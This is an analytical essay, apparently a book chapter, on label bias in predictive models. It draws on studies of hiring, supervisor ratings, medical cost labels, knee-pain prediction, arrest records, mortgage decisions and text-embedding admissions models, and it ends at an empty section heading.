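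The comparison depends most on applicants whom the algorithm approved but the screeners would have rejected. They made up about 30 percent of the approved group, and 37 percent of them passed their interviews. Cowgill reports that, compared with applicants whom both had approved, they were 14 percent more likely to pass and get an offer and 18 percent more likely to accept it. Once hired, they were 0.2 to 0.4 standard deviations more productive, measured by the code they wrote. The gains came from unconventional candidates, such as those with no referral, no previous job or a degree from a less prestigious college.

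This is better evidence than a hiring rate, because the algorithm was not trained to predict productivity. But it covers one job at one location, and the 2020 draft is unfinished, with blanks in its results and no text under its heading on the role of noise. In the same experiment, screeners who judged the algorithm's choices independently agreed with 60 percent of them, while those who knew that the algorithm had approved the applicant agreed with 85 percent. If a company trains its next model on decisions made with that knowledge, the labels will partly reflect the previous model's choices.

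### How inconsistent recruiters help a model

Cowgill's explanation is that biased recruiters are also inconsistent. Suppose a recruiter repeatedly chooses which of two applicants to interview. In each pair, one applicant comes from a little-known college and would pass the interview with probability 0.6, while the other comes from a famous college and would pass with probability 0.3. The recruiter prefers famous colleges, but irrelevant factors such as mood and weather sometimes reverse the choice.

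If the recruiter picks the little-known college in 40 percent of pairs, 24 percent of all applicants from little-known colleges get an offer (0.4 × 0.6), and 18 percent of those from famous colleges do (0.6 × 0.3). A model trained on offers will therefore always choose the little-known college, and 60 percent of its choices will pass, compared with 42 percent of the recruiter's.

The data become misleading if the recruiter is more consistent and picks the applicant from the little-known college in only 20 percent of pairs. Then 12 percent of applicants from little-known colleges get an offer, compared with 24 percent of those from famous ones. The model learns to choose the applicant from the famous college every time. Its pass rate is 30 percent, lower than the recruiter's 36 percent, because it never makes the exceptions that were the recruiter's best decisions.

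The benefit also depends on fair interviewers. Suppose the recruiter again picks the candidate from the little-known college in 40 percent of pairs, but interviewers fail half of the candidates from those colleges who deserve to pass. The offer rate for these candidates falls from 24 to 12 percent, below the 18 percent for candidates from famous colleges, and the model reproduces the recruiter's prejudice. Cowgill shows that once interviewers mark a group down heavily enough, no amount of inconsistency among recruiters will correct the model. An employer therefore needs to know who judged the candidates' outcomes as well as who selected the candidates.

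### Supervisor ratings

A manager's rating at least concerns work the employee has done. Managers can rate people in almost any job, and they can consider qualities that sales logs don't record, such as calmness with angry customers. But managers often disagree. *Comparative Analysis of the Reliability of Job Performance Ratings* (Viswesvaran, Ones and Schmidt, 1996) pooled earlier studies and found an average correlation of 0.52 between two supervisors' ratings of the same workers, where 1 would be perfect agreement and 0 none. Some of the disagreement may be legitimate, since two supervisors can see different parts of a person's work.

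Ratings are also only loosely related to output. Bommer and colleagues (1995), in *On the Interchangeability of Objective and Subjective Measures of Employee Performance*, found a correlation of about 0.39 between the two after correcting for measurement error. An employer can't tell from this figure which measure to distrust. Managers may give likeable people higher ratings, but they may also notice good work that the output figures omit.

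Studies of bias by race and sex mostly find small average differences. *A Meta-Analysis of Ratee Race Effects in Performance Ratings* (Kraiger and Ford, 1985) found that white raters gave somewhat higher ratings to white workers and Black raters to Black workers, with correlations of about 0.2 between race and rating. *A Reexamination of Black-White Mean Differences in Work Performance* (McKay and McDaniel, 2006) reported an average gap of 0.27 standard deviations in favour of white workers. *A Meta-Analysis of Gender Group Differences for Measures of Job Performance in Field Studies* (Roth, Purvis and Bobko, 2012) found a gap of 0.11 standard deviations in favour of women.

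None of these gaps directly measures bias, since a company may have trained one group better. Equal average ratings do not rule out bias, since prejudice could hide a real difference in performance. Agreement between supervisors does not show that ratings are unbiased, because two managers with the same prejudice will agree more.

A small bias in ratings can matter a good deal when a company is interested only in its best employees. Suppose two groups perform equally well and ratings follow a bell curve, but managers mark one group down by 0.2 standard deviations. If the company sets the cutoff for "top performer" at a rating that 10 percent of the favoured group reach, only about 7 percent of the other group will reach it. A model trained to predict who is a top performer would learn from that difference.

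### Promotion and length of stay

Promotion is a judgement about the next job, though it seems a firmer sign of quality than a rating because the company has committed money to it. An excellent nurse may be passed over for ward manager for good reasons, or may not want the post. Promotions are also rare and depend on vacancies. In the company that Li and colleagues studied, 8 percent of hires were promoted during the study.

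Promotion decisions can be biased against a disadvantaged group even where ratings of current work favour it. Roth, Purvis and Bobko found that supervisors rated women slightly higher than men on performance but lower on potential for promotion. Li and colleagues cite research by Benson and others in which managers wrongly judged women to have less potential within the company. An employer that switches from performance ratings to promotions in the hope of a more objective label could therefore introduce a bias against women that was absent from the ratings.

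Employers can measure length of stay almost perfectly from payroll records, without relying on anyone's opinion. The measure suits jobs in which people often leave soon after the employer has paid to train them. Hoffman, Kahn and Li used it in *Discretion in Hiring* (2018), a study of 15 companies with low-skilled service jobs. Workers hired with the help of a job test stayed about 15 percent longer than those hired without one, and the more often managers overruled the test, the sooner their hires tended to leave. These results support using the test to reduce turnover, but provide little evidence of how well anyone worked.

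Length of stay can also reflect other people's prejudice, even when leaving dates are recorded correctly. If women leave a department because their colleagues harass them, a model trained on length of stay will rate female applicants lower. The employer may be right to predict that these women would leave, but that doesn't mean they would have been worse employees.

### Field evidence from AI interviews

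Recent field experiments have begun to evaluate AI hiring tools by what happens after the interview. Jabarian and Henkel (2025), in *Voice AI in Firms*, randomly assigned 70,000 applicants to a human interviewer, an AI voice agent or a choice between the two. Human recruiters made the hiring decision in every case, using the interview and a standardised test. AI interviews raised the share of applicants who received a job offer by 12 percent, the share who started the job by 18 percent and the share still employed after 30 days by 17 percent.

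Since starts and 30-day stays rose by almost the same percentage, the people who started were about as likely to stay as before. The AI interviews led the firm to fill more jobs, but they did not pick out people who stay longer. Performance is harder to judge because, according to *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026), a review of AI recruitment, only some of the hires had performance records. Those records showed no statistically significant or economically meaningful difference. People still judged the applicants, so the experiment tests AI as a way of collecting information.

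*Better Together* (2025) reports a larger effect from adding AI interviews to screening. Finalists chosen with information from AI interviews passed their final interviews about 20 percentage points more often than those chosen by résumé screening. The measure of success is again an interviewer's approval.

*A Brave New World of Hiring* (Avery, Ip and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which professional recruiters and a widely used commercial AI tool each scored the recorded interviews of 1,019 applicants for technology jobs. The researchers looked up the applicants on LinkedIn about a year later. Applicants whose AI score was one standard deviation higher were 7.2 percentage points more likely to have found a new job or role, compared with 3.9 points for the recruiters' score. When the researchers used both scores together, the recruiters' score added almost no predictive power.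 Men made up 63 percent of the recruiters' top tenth of applicants and 42 percent of the AI tool's.

The recruiters' scores showed signs of being influenced by things other than the quality of the answers. Each applicant answered five questions, and a recruiter's score for the first answer correlated at more than 0.8 with the score for each of the others. The AI tool's scores for different answers correlated at between 0.49 and 0.56. Avery and colleagues interpret the recruiters' higher correlations as anchoring, in which a first impression influences later judgements. Recruiters' scores also varied with the time of day.

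However, whether a candidate gets a job within a year depends on another employer's hiring decision. If employers in the industry prefer confident talkers, a tool that rewards confident talk will predict their decisions well. The AI score also explained only about 2 percent of the variation in who found a new job or role. The study is good evidence that the tool predicted who would find one better than these recruiters did, but weaker evidence that it identified the better workers.

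### Output and the case of programmers

Counting output seems to avoid opinion, and programmers' output is unusually well recorded because companies store every change to their code. Cowgill used the number of lines each new engineer added and deleted per day. Either count can mislead, since a skilled programmer may solve a problem in fewer lines or improve a program by cutting it, but the two counts gave similar results. The engineers had little reason to pad their code, because colleagues reviewed each contribution and the company did not reward people for the number of lines.

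A count becomes less reliable once people know that it affects their pay or prospects. *The Measurement-Entitlement Gap* (2026), a paper on inferring human qualities from digital records, warns that employees may then improve the visible indicator instead of the work. Its examples of what such records miss include the quality of thought between keystrokes and the conversation that made an email unnecessary. Similarly, a count of code produced would miss the work of a senior engineer who spends the morning talking a colleague out of a bad design.

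AI coding tools have made it much easier to produce the output that companies count. An employer that uses the number of pull requests (proposed code changes) as its label now risks measuring who relies most on AI. It also cannot safely combine records from before and after the tools arrived, because the same count no longer represents the same amount of work. Releases and downloads are closer to the purpose of software, but many people contribute to each product, so it is hard to derive a label for one programmer from either figure.

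## Medical spending and arrest as labels

Hospitals and courts also take labels from records kept for other purposes. Many American health systems choose patients for extra care by predicting their medical spending, and many courts judge a defendant's risk of reoffending by estimating the chance of another arrest. A hospital can check spending against diagnoses and blood tests, and switch to a better label if spending turns out to be a poor measure of health. Nobody keeps a comparable record of who has committed crimes, so the error in arrest records is much harder to measure or remove.

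### Patients chosen by expected cost

Care-management programmes give people with complex illnesses dedicated nurses and extra appointments. They are expensive, so health systems use software to find the patients who would benefit most. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examines one of the most widely used products. Health systems apply such tools to about 200 million Americans a year, by industry estimates.

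The study compared 43,539 white and 6,079 Black insured patients at a large academic hospital between 2013 and 2015. The software used a year of each patient's insurance claims to estimate their total medical costs in the following year. The claims data included age, diagnoses, medications and costs, but not race. The hospital automatically identified patients for the programme if their estimated costs were above the 97th percentile, and asked doctors to consider anyone above the 55th.

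The decision criterion was the need for extra care, and the label was next year's spending. Black and white patients with similar scores went on to have similar spending. Among the top 5 percent of scores, Black patients cost $35,541 on average and white patients $34,059. But Black patients were sicker than white patients with the same score, with more severe diabetes, high blood pressure, kidney failure and anaemia. At the 97th percentile of scores, Black patients had 4.8 active chronic conditions on average, compared with 3.8 for white patients.

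If *R* is the score, *C* the next year's cost and *H* the number of chronic conditions, the two findings are:

E[*C* | *R*, Black] ≈ E[*C* | *R*, white]

E[*H* | *R*, Black] > E[*H* | *R*, white]

Here E is the average over the patients described by the terms after the bar. Both lines can hold because equally ill patients did not cost the same. With the number of chronic conditions held constant, Black patients cost $1,801 a year less than white patients, about a quarter of the average white patient's cost of $7,540. A Black patient and a white patient with the same expected cost are therefore usually not equally ill, but a model that predicts cost correctly will give them the same score.

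A simple comparison of average spending would not have shown this. Black patients in the sample cost more than white patients, averaging $8,442 a year, and had slightly higher scores. But they were also much sicker, with an average of 1.9 active chronic conditions compared with 1.2, and the extra spending was too small to match the difference in illness.

The study could not establish why the spending gap arose. Even insured patients may lack transport, childcare or time off work, and some distrust doctors or meet doctors who underestimate their pain. Black patients had lower costs for surgery and specialists and higher costs for emergency visits and dialysis, as one would expect if many of them got treatment late. If late treatment also means late diagnosis, the count of chronic conditions understates how ill Black patients were, and the true spending gap is wider than the measured one.

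### What happened when the label changed

Black patients made up 17.7 percent of those above the 97th percentile. Obermeyer and colleagues simulated replacing a white patient just above this cutoff with a Black patient just below it whenever the Black patient had more chronic conditions. They repeated the swap until Black and white patients at the cutoff were equally ill, which raised the Black share to 46.5 percent.

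This figure measures the size of the gap, but it does not predict the effect of a better label. The simulation only replaced white patients with Black patients, so it left out any white patients below the cutoff who were sicker than those above it. A hospital that ranked all patients by illness would admit some of these white patients too.

For a more realistic estimate, Obermeyer and colleagues trained three new models on the same patients and features, changing only the label. The first predicted total costs, the second avoidable costs (those from emergency visits and hospital stays), and the third the number of chronic conditions that would flare up. The researchers then looked at the 3 percent of patients whom each model scored highest.

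| Label used in training | Share of all costs in the top 3% | Share of avoidable costs | Share of active chronic conditions | Black patients in the top 3% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable costs | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Chronic conditions | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Replacing total costs with chronic conditions as the label nearly doubled the Black share. It made the model worse at finding expensive patients, but only slightly worse at finding those who would need emergency care or hospitalization. The patients it selected accounted for 18.2 percent of avoidable costs, compared with 18.7 percent under the total-cost label. A hospital that mainly wants to prevent emergencies would therefore lose very little by making the change.

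Doctors made the final decision about who joined the programme, but they corrected only a little of the bias. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2 percent were Black. Choosing at random among patients with similar scores would have given 18.3 percent, and choosing those with the worst predicted health would have given 26.9 percent.

The software's manufacturer repeated the analysis on its own data on 3.7 million patients. At the same scores, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients. The manufacturer and the researchers then kept the same features and training method but replaced the cost label with an index of cost and health. This cut the excess by 84 percent, to 7,758. The label was therefore responsible for most of the gap, though some improvement was to be expected because the new label included health, which the test also measured.

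### Cost labels since 2019

Some hospitals still select patients by predicted cost. In December 2024, UCLA Health began using a cost model to choose patients on Medicare Advantage, a privately run form of public insurance, for a care-management programme. Cost is easier to defend as a label here because the programme's stated goal is to reduce the use of care. But a nurse can't necessarily reduce the use of care by expensive patients, so UCLA planned a randomised evaluation.

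*Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research* (2026) argues that the cost label would have passed a conventional test of validity. The claim is reasonable if the test only checks whether cost is well measured and predicts the use of care. Cost and illness are also highly correlated across all patients, so even a test against illness could have passed the label if it ignored race. But Obermeyer and colleagues found the fault by ordinary means, comparing the scores with a second measure of need separately for each racial group.

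Such a check may not need much data. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* (2025) tests a tool called AEquity on the same problem. The researchers took 1,024 patients, balanced by race and amounting to 3 percent of the available data, and labelled them by total costs, avoidable costs and chronic conditions in turn. They report that this was enough to find the least biased label. (*Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* uses the case to study which features a model should include.)

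### Patients' own reports of pain

The hospital's records already included chronic conditions, but sometimes a better label has to come from the patients. Obermeyer and Mullainathan, who worked on the spending study, later studied knee pain with Emma Pierson and others. Black patients with osteoarthritis report more pain than white patients whose X-rays look equally bad to a radiologist. Something outside the knee, such as stress, could be making their pain worse, or radiologists' grades could be missing damage inside the knee. The standard grading system comes from decades-old research on white British patients.

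Pierson and colleagues (2021) trained a model to predict, from a knee X-ray, the pain score that the patient had reported for that knee. A model trained on radiologists' grades, the more obvious label, would learn to miss whatever radiologists miss. The team used 25,049 X-ray observations from 2,877 people and tested the model on another 1,295 people.

In the test group, Black patients' pain scores were 10.6 points worse than other patients' on a 100-point scale. Among people with the same grade from a radiologist, the gap was 9.7 points, so the grades accounted for 9 percent of it. Among people with the same model score, the gap was 6.1 points, so the model accounted for 43 percent. The model also accounted for about twice as much of the pain gap between income groups as the grades did.

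A patient's report of knee pain can reflect stress or poor sleep as well as damage to the knee. The study reduces much of this problem by giving the model only the X-ray, which does not show how a patient sleeps. The model might still have learned to recognise race from the image and predicted more pain for Black patients on that basis. The researchers checked for this and found that the model predicted pain better than the grades did within each racial group.

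The results suggest that radiologists' grades understate knee damage in Black patients, but they do not show by how much. The model explained only 16 percent of the variation in pain, compared with 10 percent for the grades, and the researchers could not say which features of the knee it used. If surgeons relied on its scores, the share of Black patients' knees that qualified for a replacement might rise from 11 to 22 percent. The study did not test whether those patients would benefit from surgery.

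Every hospital has X-rays with a radiologist's interpretation, but X-rays paired with the better label, patients' experience of pain, are much harder to find, according to National Academies slides on the study. Pierson and colleagues had them because an earlier, publicly funded research project had asked thousands of people about their knees.

### Offences, arrests and convictions

A court has to rely on official records to measure reoffending, because asking defendants would not give it a better measure. A crime leads to an arrest record only if somebody reports it or a police officer sees it, the police identify a suspect, and an officer makes an arrest. A conviction also requires a prosecutor to bring charges and a court to find the person guilty or accept a guilty plea.

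A short formula shows how missed offenders and wrongful arrests combine in the label. Let *p* be the share of a group who reoffend, *d* the chance that police arrest someone who reoffends, and *f* the chance that they arrest someone who does not. The share of the group with a positive label is then:

P(*Y* = 1) = *pd* + (1 − *p*)*f*

Suppose police arrest 30 percent of the people in a group. This could happen if half of the group reoffend and police arrest 60 percent of them and nobody else (0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3). It could also happen if a quarter reoffend and police arrest 90 percent of them and 10 percent of everybody else (0.25 × 0.9 + 0.75 × 0.1 = 0.3). The arrest records look the same in both cases, even though twice as many people reoffend in the first. For the same reason, arrest rates alone can't show whether two groups reoffend at different rates.

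Using convictions reduces *f*, because a court demands stronger evidence than an arresting officer. But it also reduces *d*, since prosecutors drop cases against some guilty people, and it adds any bias of prosecutors, judges and juries. *It's COMPASlicated* (Bao, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) points out that there is no ground truth to calibrate any of these measures against. The accuracy of arrest as a label depends a good deal on the type of crime.

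### Drug offences and the effect of patrols

The evidence of bias against Black people is strongest for drug offences. A robbery usually has a victim who can call the police, but someone who buys drugs will not report the sale. Police mostly discover drug offences by looking for them, so arrest records depend on where they look and whom they search. *On the Validity of Arrest as a Proxy for Offense* (Fogliato, Xiang and colleagues, 2021) reports ample evidence that racial minorities face a higher risk of arrest for drug and traffic offences.

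These arrests can make up a large part of a label that seems to be about serious crime. New York City commissioned a tool to decide which defendants were suitable for supervised release before trial, and used arrest for another felony as the label. Lum and Shah (2019) found, in *Measures of Fairness for New York City's Supervised Release Risk Assessment Tool*, that about 30 percent of the felony arrests in the tool's data were for drugs and another 9 percent for possessing weapons. The arrests came from early 2009, near the peak of stop-and-frisk, a policy of stopping and searching people in the street. Black and Latino people made up 87 percent of those stopped between 2009 and 2011, and a federal court later ruled that the city had applied the policy in a racially discriminatory way.

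In Manhattan, the data contained 4.51 felony drug arrests for every 1,000 Black residents and 0.29 for every 1,000 white residents, a ratio of more than 15 to 1. In the Bronx, the ratio was less than 3 to 1. Racial differences in drug use or dealing are unlikely to vary so much between neighbouring boroughs. But the files recorded where police made each arrest, not where the person lived, so visitors may have inflated Manhattan's figures. Lum and Shah also could not tell which arrests began with a street stop. Their figures are good reason to distrust arrests as a label, but they do not measure how much of the gap is error.

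Drug records can also influence the patrols that produce the next set of records. Suppose a city's two districts each have 100 drug offences a month, and each of its 100 patrols finds one. If the city happens to send 60 patrols to the east and 40 to the west, it will record 60 offences in the east and 40 in the west. A department that divides next month's patrols in proportion to these records will repeat the 60–40 split indefinitely, and the split will seem justified each month because it matches the records. A department that moves ten more patrols each month to whichever district has more recorded crime will send 70 to the east next month and 80 the month after.

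Lum and Isaac (2016) simulated this process with drug crime records from Oakland, California, and a published algorithm for predicting where crime will occur. Using a national survey, they estimated that drug users were spread fairly evenly across the city. But the algorithm directed police mainly to poorer neighbourhoods with many Black and Hispanic residents, where most drug crime had been recorded. It would have targeted Black people at about twice the rate of white people. When Lum and Isaac added the extra offences that police would discover in the targeted places, the algorithm predicted crime there with greater confidence.

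This was a simulation, so it shows what could happen rather than what a police force did. The survey measured drug use, but some of the arrests may have been for dealing, which could be less evenly spread. The effect should be weaker for burglary or assault, because victims report many of those crimes regardless of where police patrol.

A list of people can have a similar effect to a map. Cofone describes Chicago's Strategic Subject List, which was meant to predict who would become involved in gun violence. Police allegedly used it as an informal list of suspects after shootings. If so, being on the list would have made a person more likely to be arrested, even if they were no more likely to be involved in a shooting.

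### Violent crime

Researchers who defend arrest as a measure of violent offending rely heavily on victim surveys, which cover unreported crimes and in which victims describe the offender. Fogliato and colleagues summarise the evidence as showing that the racial make-up of the violent offenders victims describe roughly matches that of the people police arrest. For example, if victims say that 40 percent of robbers were Black and 40 percent of the people arrested for robbery are Black, then robberies by Black and white offenders lead to arrest about equally often. Beck and Blumstein concluded from such evidence that arrests for violent crime could be an almost racially unbiased measure.

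The comparison relies on surveys of victims, so it cannot cover murder, and victims may misjudge an offender's race. Because it uses totals, it could also miss errors that cancel out across cities.

Fogliato and colleagues calculated how often police made an arrest after a crime came to their attention. They used reports from police agencies in 16 states between 2007 and 2016, and kept about 3.5 million incidents with one victim and one offender, each recorded as Black or white.

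| Offence | Incidents | Arrest rate, white offenders | Arrest rate, Black offenders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Murder | 9,181 | 73% | 67% |
| Rape | 103,309 | 27% | 25% |
| Robbery | 101,133 | 36% | 19% |
| Aggravated assault | 596,324 | 62% | 44% |
| Simple assault | 2,669,399 | 57% | 43% |

Police were more likely to arrest white offenders for every type of crime. This fits an older study of violent crime by juveniles, which found that police arrested only 34.2 percent of the young offenders whom victims described and were more likely to arrest the white ones (Youth Today, *Is Race a Factor in Arrests?*, 2003).

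Most of the gap in arrest rates between Black and white offenders comes from differences between places. In Memphis, 26 percent of simple assaults led to an arrest, compared with 54 percent in and around Nashville. Within each area, police arrested Black and white offenders at similar rates. But Memphis accounted for 51 percent of Tennessee's incidents with Black offenders and 5 percent of those with white offenders, so the statewide gap was 20 percentage points. Detroit had a similar effect on Michigan's figures.

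Fogliato and colleagues offer two explanations. Police may put less effort into solving the less serious crimes when the victims are Black, and residents who distrust the police may be less willing to help. Their data cannot separate the two. They also tried to isolate the effect of an offender's race by adjusting for the victim, the weapon, the location and other details. The estimated effect was small for assaults and changed direction depending on which incidents they included, so they drew no causal conclusion.

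If these figures are right, arrests for robbery and assault understate offending by Black people relative to white people, the opposite of the error in drug arrests. The gap is smaller for people who offend often, because a label such as "arrested within two years" requires only one arrest. At the robbery rates in the table, the chance of arrest after one robbery is 19 percent for a Black person and 36 percent for a white person. After five robberies, if the chance is the same each time, the probability of at least one arrest is 65 percent (1 − 0.81⁵) and 89 percent (1 − 0.64⁵), respectively. The ratio between the two groups therefore falls from about 1.9 to 1.4.

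However, the study covers only *d*, the chance that an offender is arrested. It has no data on *f*, because the police reports do not show which arrests were wrongful. If police arrest innocent Black people more often than innocent white people, this would bias the label in the other direction, and the data do not show which error is larger. The study also leaves out unreported crimes and crimes committed by groups, and it counts most Hispanic people as white.

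Arrest labels have sources of error other than race. Rape has a low arrest rate in both groups, so a tool trained on arrests can badly underestimate the risk that a sex offender will reoffend. A criminal record may matter even more. Stolzenberg, D'Alessio and Flexon (2020), in *The Usual Suspects*, found that suspects with a record were about 29 times more likely to be arrested than those without one, perhaps partly because police can more easily identify someone already in their files. Black suspects were no more likely to be arrested overall, but those with a record and a white victim were almost three times more likely. Arrest labels may therefore exaggerate how much more often people with records reoffend.

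### Cofone's figures on arrest

Cofone argues that a model trained on arrests will be biased against Black people because there is "abundant empirical evidence of arrests being racially biased." His argument is reasonable for drug offences, but several of his figures do not support it for violent crime.

He argues that police arrest Black people more readily, and as part of his evidence he puts the gap in the probability of arrest at 9 to 22 percent, citing D'Alessio and Stolzenberg (2003) among others. But according to Fogliato and colleagues, D'Alessio and Stolzenberg found that robberies and assaults were more likely to lead to an arrest when the offender was white, and found no significant difference for rape after taking the circumstances into account.

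Cofone also cites Lantz and Wenger (2020) for an estimate that Black suspects are more than twice as likely to be arrested. But Fogliato and colleagues describe the same study as finding that incidents with Black offenders led to fewer arrests overall, and that when a Black and a white person offended together, the Black partner was slightly more likely to be arrested. The two descriptions might be compatible if the larger figure is a ratio of odds within pairs. For example, if police arrest both partners or neither in 90 of 100 pairs, only the Black partner in seven, and only the white partner in three, the ratio is more than two to one, but police have arrested only four more Black people than white people.

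Cofone's claim that Black people are arrested for violent crime at a higher rate than white people but convicted at a lower rate relies on figures that do not measure rates. Of the people convicted of violent felonies in 2006, 39 percent were Black and 58 percent were white. Because there are far more white than Black Americans, Black people had the higher conviction rate per head. Calculating how often arrests led to convictions would require arrest and conviction figures for the same cases, but Cofone's arrest figures are from 2015.

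Cofone adds that Black people do not commit more violent crime once researchers control for poverty, neighbourhood and policing. That is relevant to why people offend, but not to whether the label is correct. If poverty leads someone to commit a robbery and the police arrest them for it, the arrest record is accurate even if the poverty is unjust.

A meta-analysis by Kochel, Wilson and Mastrofski (2011) provides better support. According to Cofone, it found that officers were consistently more likely to arrest Black suspects. This can be consistent with the evidence from the 16 states, because police have to find a suspect before deciding whether to make an arrest. Suppose police find 40 percent of Black offenders and arrest 80 percent of those they find, but find 70 percent of white offenders and arrest 60 percent of those. Officers are then more likely to arrest the Black offenders they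 find, but 32 percent of all Black offenders are arrested, compared with 42 percent of all white offenders.

Cofone's broader point is that a perfect predictor of arrest could still misjudge who will reoffend, and this holds whichever direction the bias in arrest records runs. To correct the bias, however, a developer needs to know its direction. A developer who assumed that all arrest records exaggerate Black offending, and adjusted a robbery model to compensate, could make the model's errors worse.

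### Missed court dates and self-reported crime

Some criminal justice labels could be improved. The New York bail study used missed court dates, which courts record accurately. But Bao and colleagues note that the legally relevant risk is flight, and that most tools count every absence as flight. People also miss court because they could not get time off work, find transport or keep track of the schedule, and these problems are more common among poorer defendants. Courts could distinguish flight from other absences by recording why people were absent and whether they later came back. The distinction also affects how a court should respond, since text-message reminders may help people who forget their court dates but not people who have fled.

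For reoffending, the main alternative to arrest records is to ask people what they have done. Bao and colleagues cite evidence that adding self-reports to official records gives a more accurate measure of violence and other crime. Researchers can promise to keep the answers confidential, which gives people less reason to lie. A court that used the answers to set bail or decide on parole could not promise that, so self-reports are more useful for estimating the error in arrest records than for replacing them.

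## How a trained model passes on the bias in its labels

If a court has no better label than arrest, it has to train its model on arrests. The model estimates the average label of people who share the same features, so errors in their arrest records affect the estimate. If those errors fall on one group, they shift that group's scores to the extent that the features predict membership in that group.

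### What a model learns from a biased label

Training adjusts a model until its predictions are as close as possible to the labels. With enough data and a flexible enough model, the prediction for a person with features *X* approaches the average label among everyone with those features, E[*Y* | *X*].

The invented company's records marked all 250 good employees in group A as good, but only 150 of the 250 in group B. If applicants' CVs reveal their group and nothing else, the model will give everyone in group A a score of 0.5 (250/500) and everyone in group B a score of 0.3 (150/500). If the CVs reveal nothing at all, everyone will get 0.4 (400/1,000). The correct score is 0.5 in both cases. The single score of 0.4 treats the groups equally but underrates everyone, because the 100 good employees who were not marked as good lower the average. Data on another million applicants would only make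 the model's estimates of the same wrong averages more precise.

A cut-off can widen the gap. If the company accepts everyone who scores above 0.4 and the CVs reveal the group, it accepts all of group A and nobody from group B, although its own records mark 30 percent of group B as good. Real CVs also contain information about ability, which usually makes the effect less extreme. Hall, van der Maaten and colleagues (2022), in *A Systematic Study of Bias Amplification*, found that models exaggerate the group differences in their training data mainly when group membership is easier to recognise than the outcome they are meant to predict.

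A developer can also create label bias when filling gaps in the records. A model trained only on the performance of people a company hired may favour the group its recruiters disliked. If the developer also enters a 0 for everyone the recruiters rejected, every good applicant among them counts as a failure. *Bias In, Bias Out?* proves that the more prejudiced the recruiters were, the less the model then favours that group.

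### Mortgage decisions with added bias

Researchers seldom know how biased a real label is, so they often add a known amount of bias to real records and see how much of it the model reproduces. Tenev (2024) did this in *De-Biasing Models of Biased Decisions* with 2,067,993 American mortgage applications from 2018. Lenders had denied 9.5 percent of Hispanic or Latino applicants and 6.2 percent of everyone else. Tenev changed randomly selected approvals to denials for Hispanic or Latino applicants, which raised their denial rate in the training data to 19.3 percent.

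The model's features included credit score, debt relative to income, property value, state and county, but not ethnicity. It still denied 17.3 percent of Hispanic and Latino applicants, so about four-fifths of the increase in denials remained. The applicants who had lost their loans were selected at random, so the model could not identify them from its features. Instead, it lowered the chances of approval for people whose finances and location resembled those of Hispanic and Latino applicants in general.

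In a second test, Tenev switched approvals to denials in the neighbourhoods with the largest share of Hispanic residents, regardless of the applicant's ethnicity. The model again reproduced many of these denials, although its only location data was the county, which is much larger than a neighbourhood.

### How much of the bias gets through

Isley, Gaebler and Goel (2026), in *Mitigating Label Bias with Interpretable Rubric Embeddings*, derive a formula for how much label bias a trained model passes on. They used 1,112 applications to a master's programme in public policy. Admissions officers had scored each application from 4 to 20, with most scores between 10 and 17. The researchers treated these scores as *Y*\*. They then created biased labels by adding a random amount, averaging *b* points, to each man's score and subtracting a similar amount from each woman's. They raised *b* from 0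 to 2.5, where men had an average advantage of five points.

The model needed numerical inputs, so the researchers converted the essays, letters, résumés and transcripts into text embeddings. These are lists of numbers that a language model computes from documents, with similar lists for similar documents. Each application became about 1,000 numbers, with no separate entry for the applicant's sex.

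They measured the model's bias with an adapted correspondence experiment, in which researchers send employers applications that differ only in the applicant's name. Here, a language model produced a male and a female version of each application by changing names, pronouns, titles and references to groups such as fraternities. The audit bias is the average score of the male versions minus that of the female versions.

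Let *R* be the numerical representation of an application, and π(*R*) the probability that it comes from a man. Let *β*ₘ and *β*ᶠ be the average errors in men's and women's labels. If the errors depend only on sex, the model learns:

E[*Y* | *R*] = E[*Y*\* | *R*] + *β*ᶠ + (*β*ₘ − *β*ᶠ) π(*R*)

Switching from the female to the male version of an application leaves *β*ᶠ unchanged, so it drops out:

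audit bias = audit bias with correct labels + (*β*ₘ − *β*ᶠ) × average change in π(*R*)

The added bias therefore equals the difference in label bias between the sexes multiplied by how strongly the representation reveals sex. In these embeddings, switching versions changed π by 0.91 on average, out of a maximum of 1. If *b* is 1, the labels favour men by two points, so the model's audit bias rises by about 1.8 points. A model trained to predict applicants' gender from the embeddings had an AUC of 99.6 percent.

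The AUC alone does not determine how much label bias a model passes on. Embeddings from another language model predicted gender almost as well, with an AUC of 98.2 percent, but swapping the names and pronouns changed π by only 0.67. The same two-point difference in the labels would then add about 1.3 points. This is because the formula depends on how far the estimated probability π moves, whereas the AUC measures how reliably men rank above women.

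The researchers also simulated admitting the 20 percent of applicants with the highest predictions. As the men's advantage grew, the share of women admitted fell almost to zero. The average original score of the admitted class fell too, because less qualified men replaced better qualified women. Deleting names and pronouns does not fully prevent this, since models could still predict gender from embeddings of the edited documents with an AUC of 81.3 percent.

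### The same symptoms without biased labels

A model can fail this audit even if its labels are sound. The embedding model scored the female versions 0.64 points higher on average, give or take 0.56, when no systematic advantage was added for men. The admissions officers may have favoured women, but Isley and colleagues think the embeddings failed to capture something relevant to admission.

Suppose officers reward public service, women do more of it, and the embeddings do not record it well. Signs that an applicant is a woman will then predict a higher score, so the model will reward those signs. In a linear model, the audit bias is a sum over features:

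audit bias = Σⱼ *s*ⱼ*α*ⱼ

Here *s*ⱼ is the average change in feature *j* when the application switches from female to male, and *α*ⱼ is the weight the model gives that feature. The weights can favour one sex because the features stand in for missing information, because the labels are biased, or both.

Two results support the researchers' explanation. Models with a broader set of features, including information about past student performance that the embeddings capture poorly, showed almost no audit bias when trained without the added advantage. The officers' scores for men and women differed by 0.17 points after adjustment for applicants' qualifications, a difference too small to distinguish from zero.

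Amazon's recruiting tool, which marked down résumés containing the word "women's", could have had the same problem. The penalty could have come from prejudiced hiring decisions used as labels, or from résumé data that left out some relevant experience more common among the male applicants. Correcting the labels would address only the first cause, while the second would require adding the missing experience to the data.

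The two faults can also cancel each other out. By the formula, labels that favoured men by 0.7 points would add about 0.64 points of audit bias in the admissions experiment, just enough to offset the model's original preference for the female versions. An audit would then find no bias even though the labels were biased.

### When an extra feature makes a model worse

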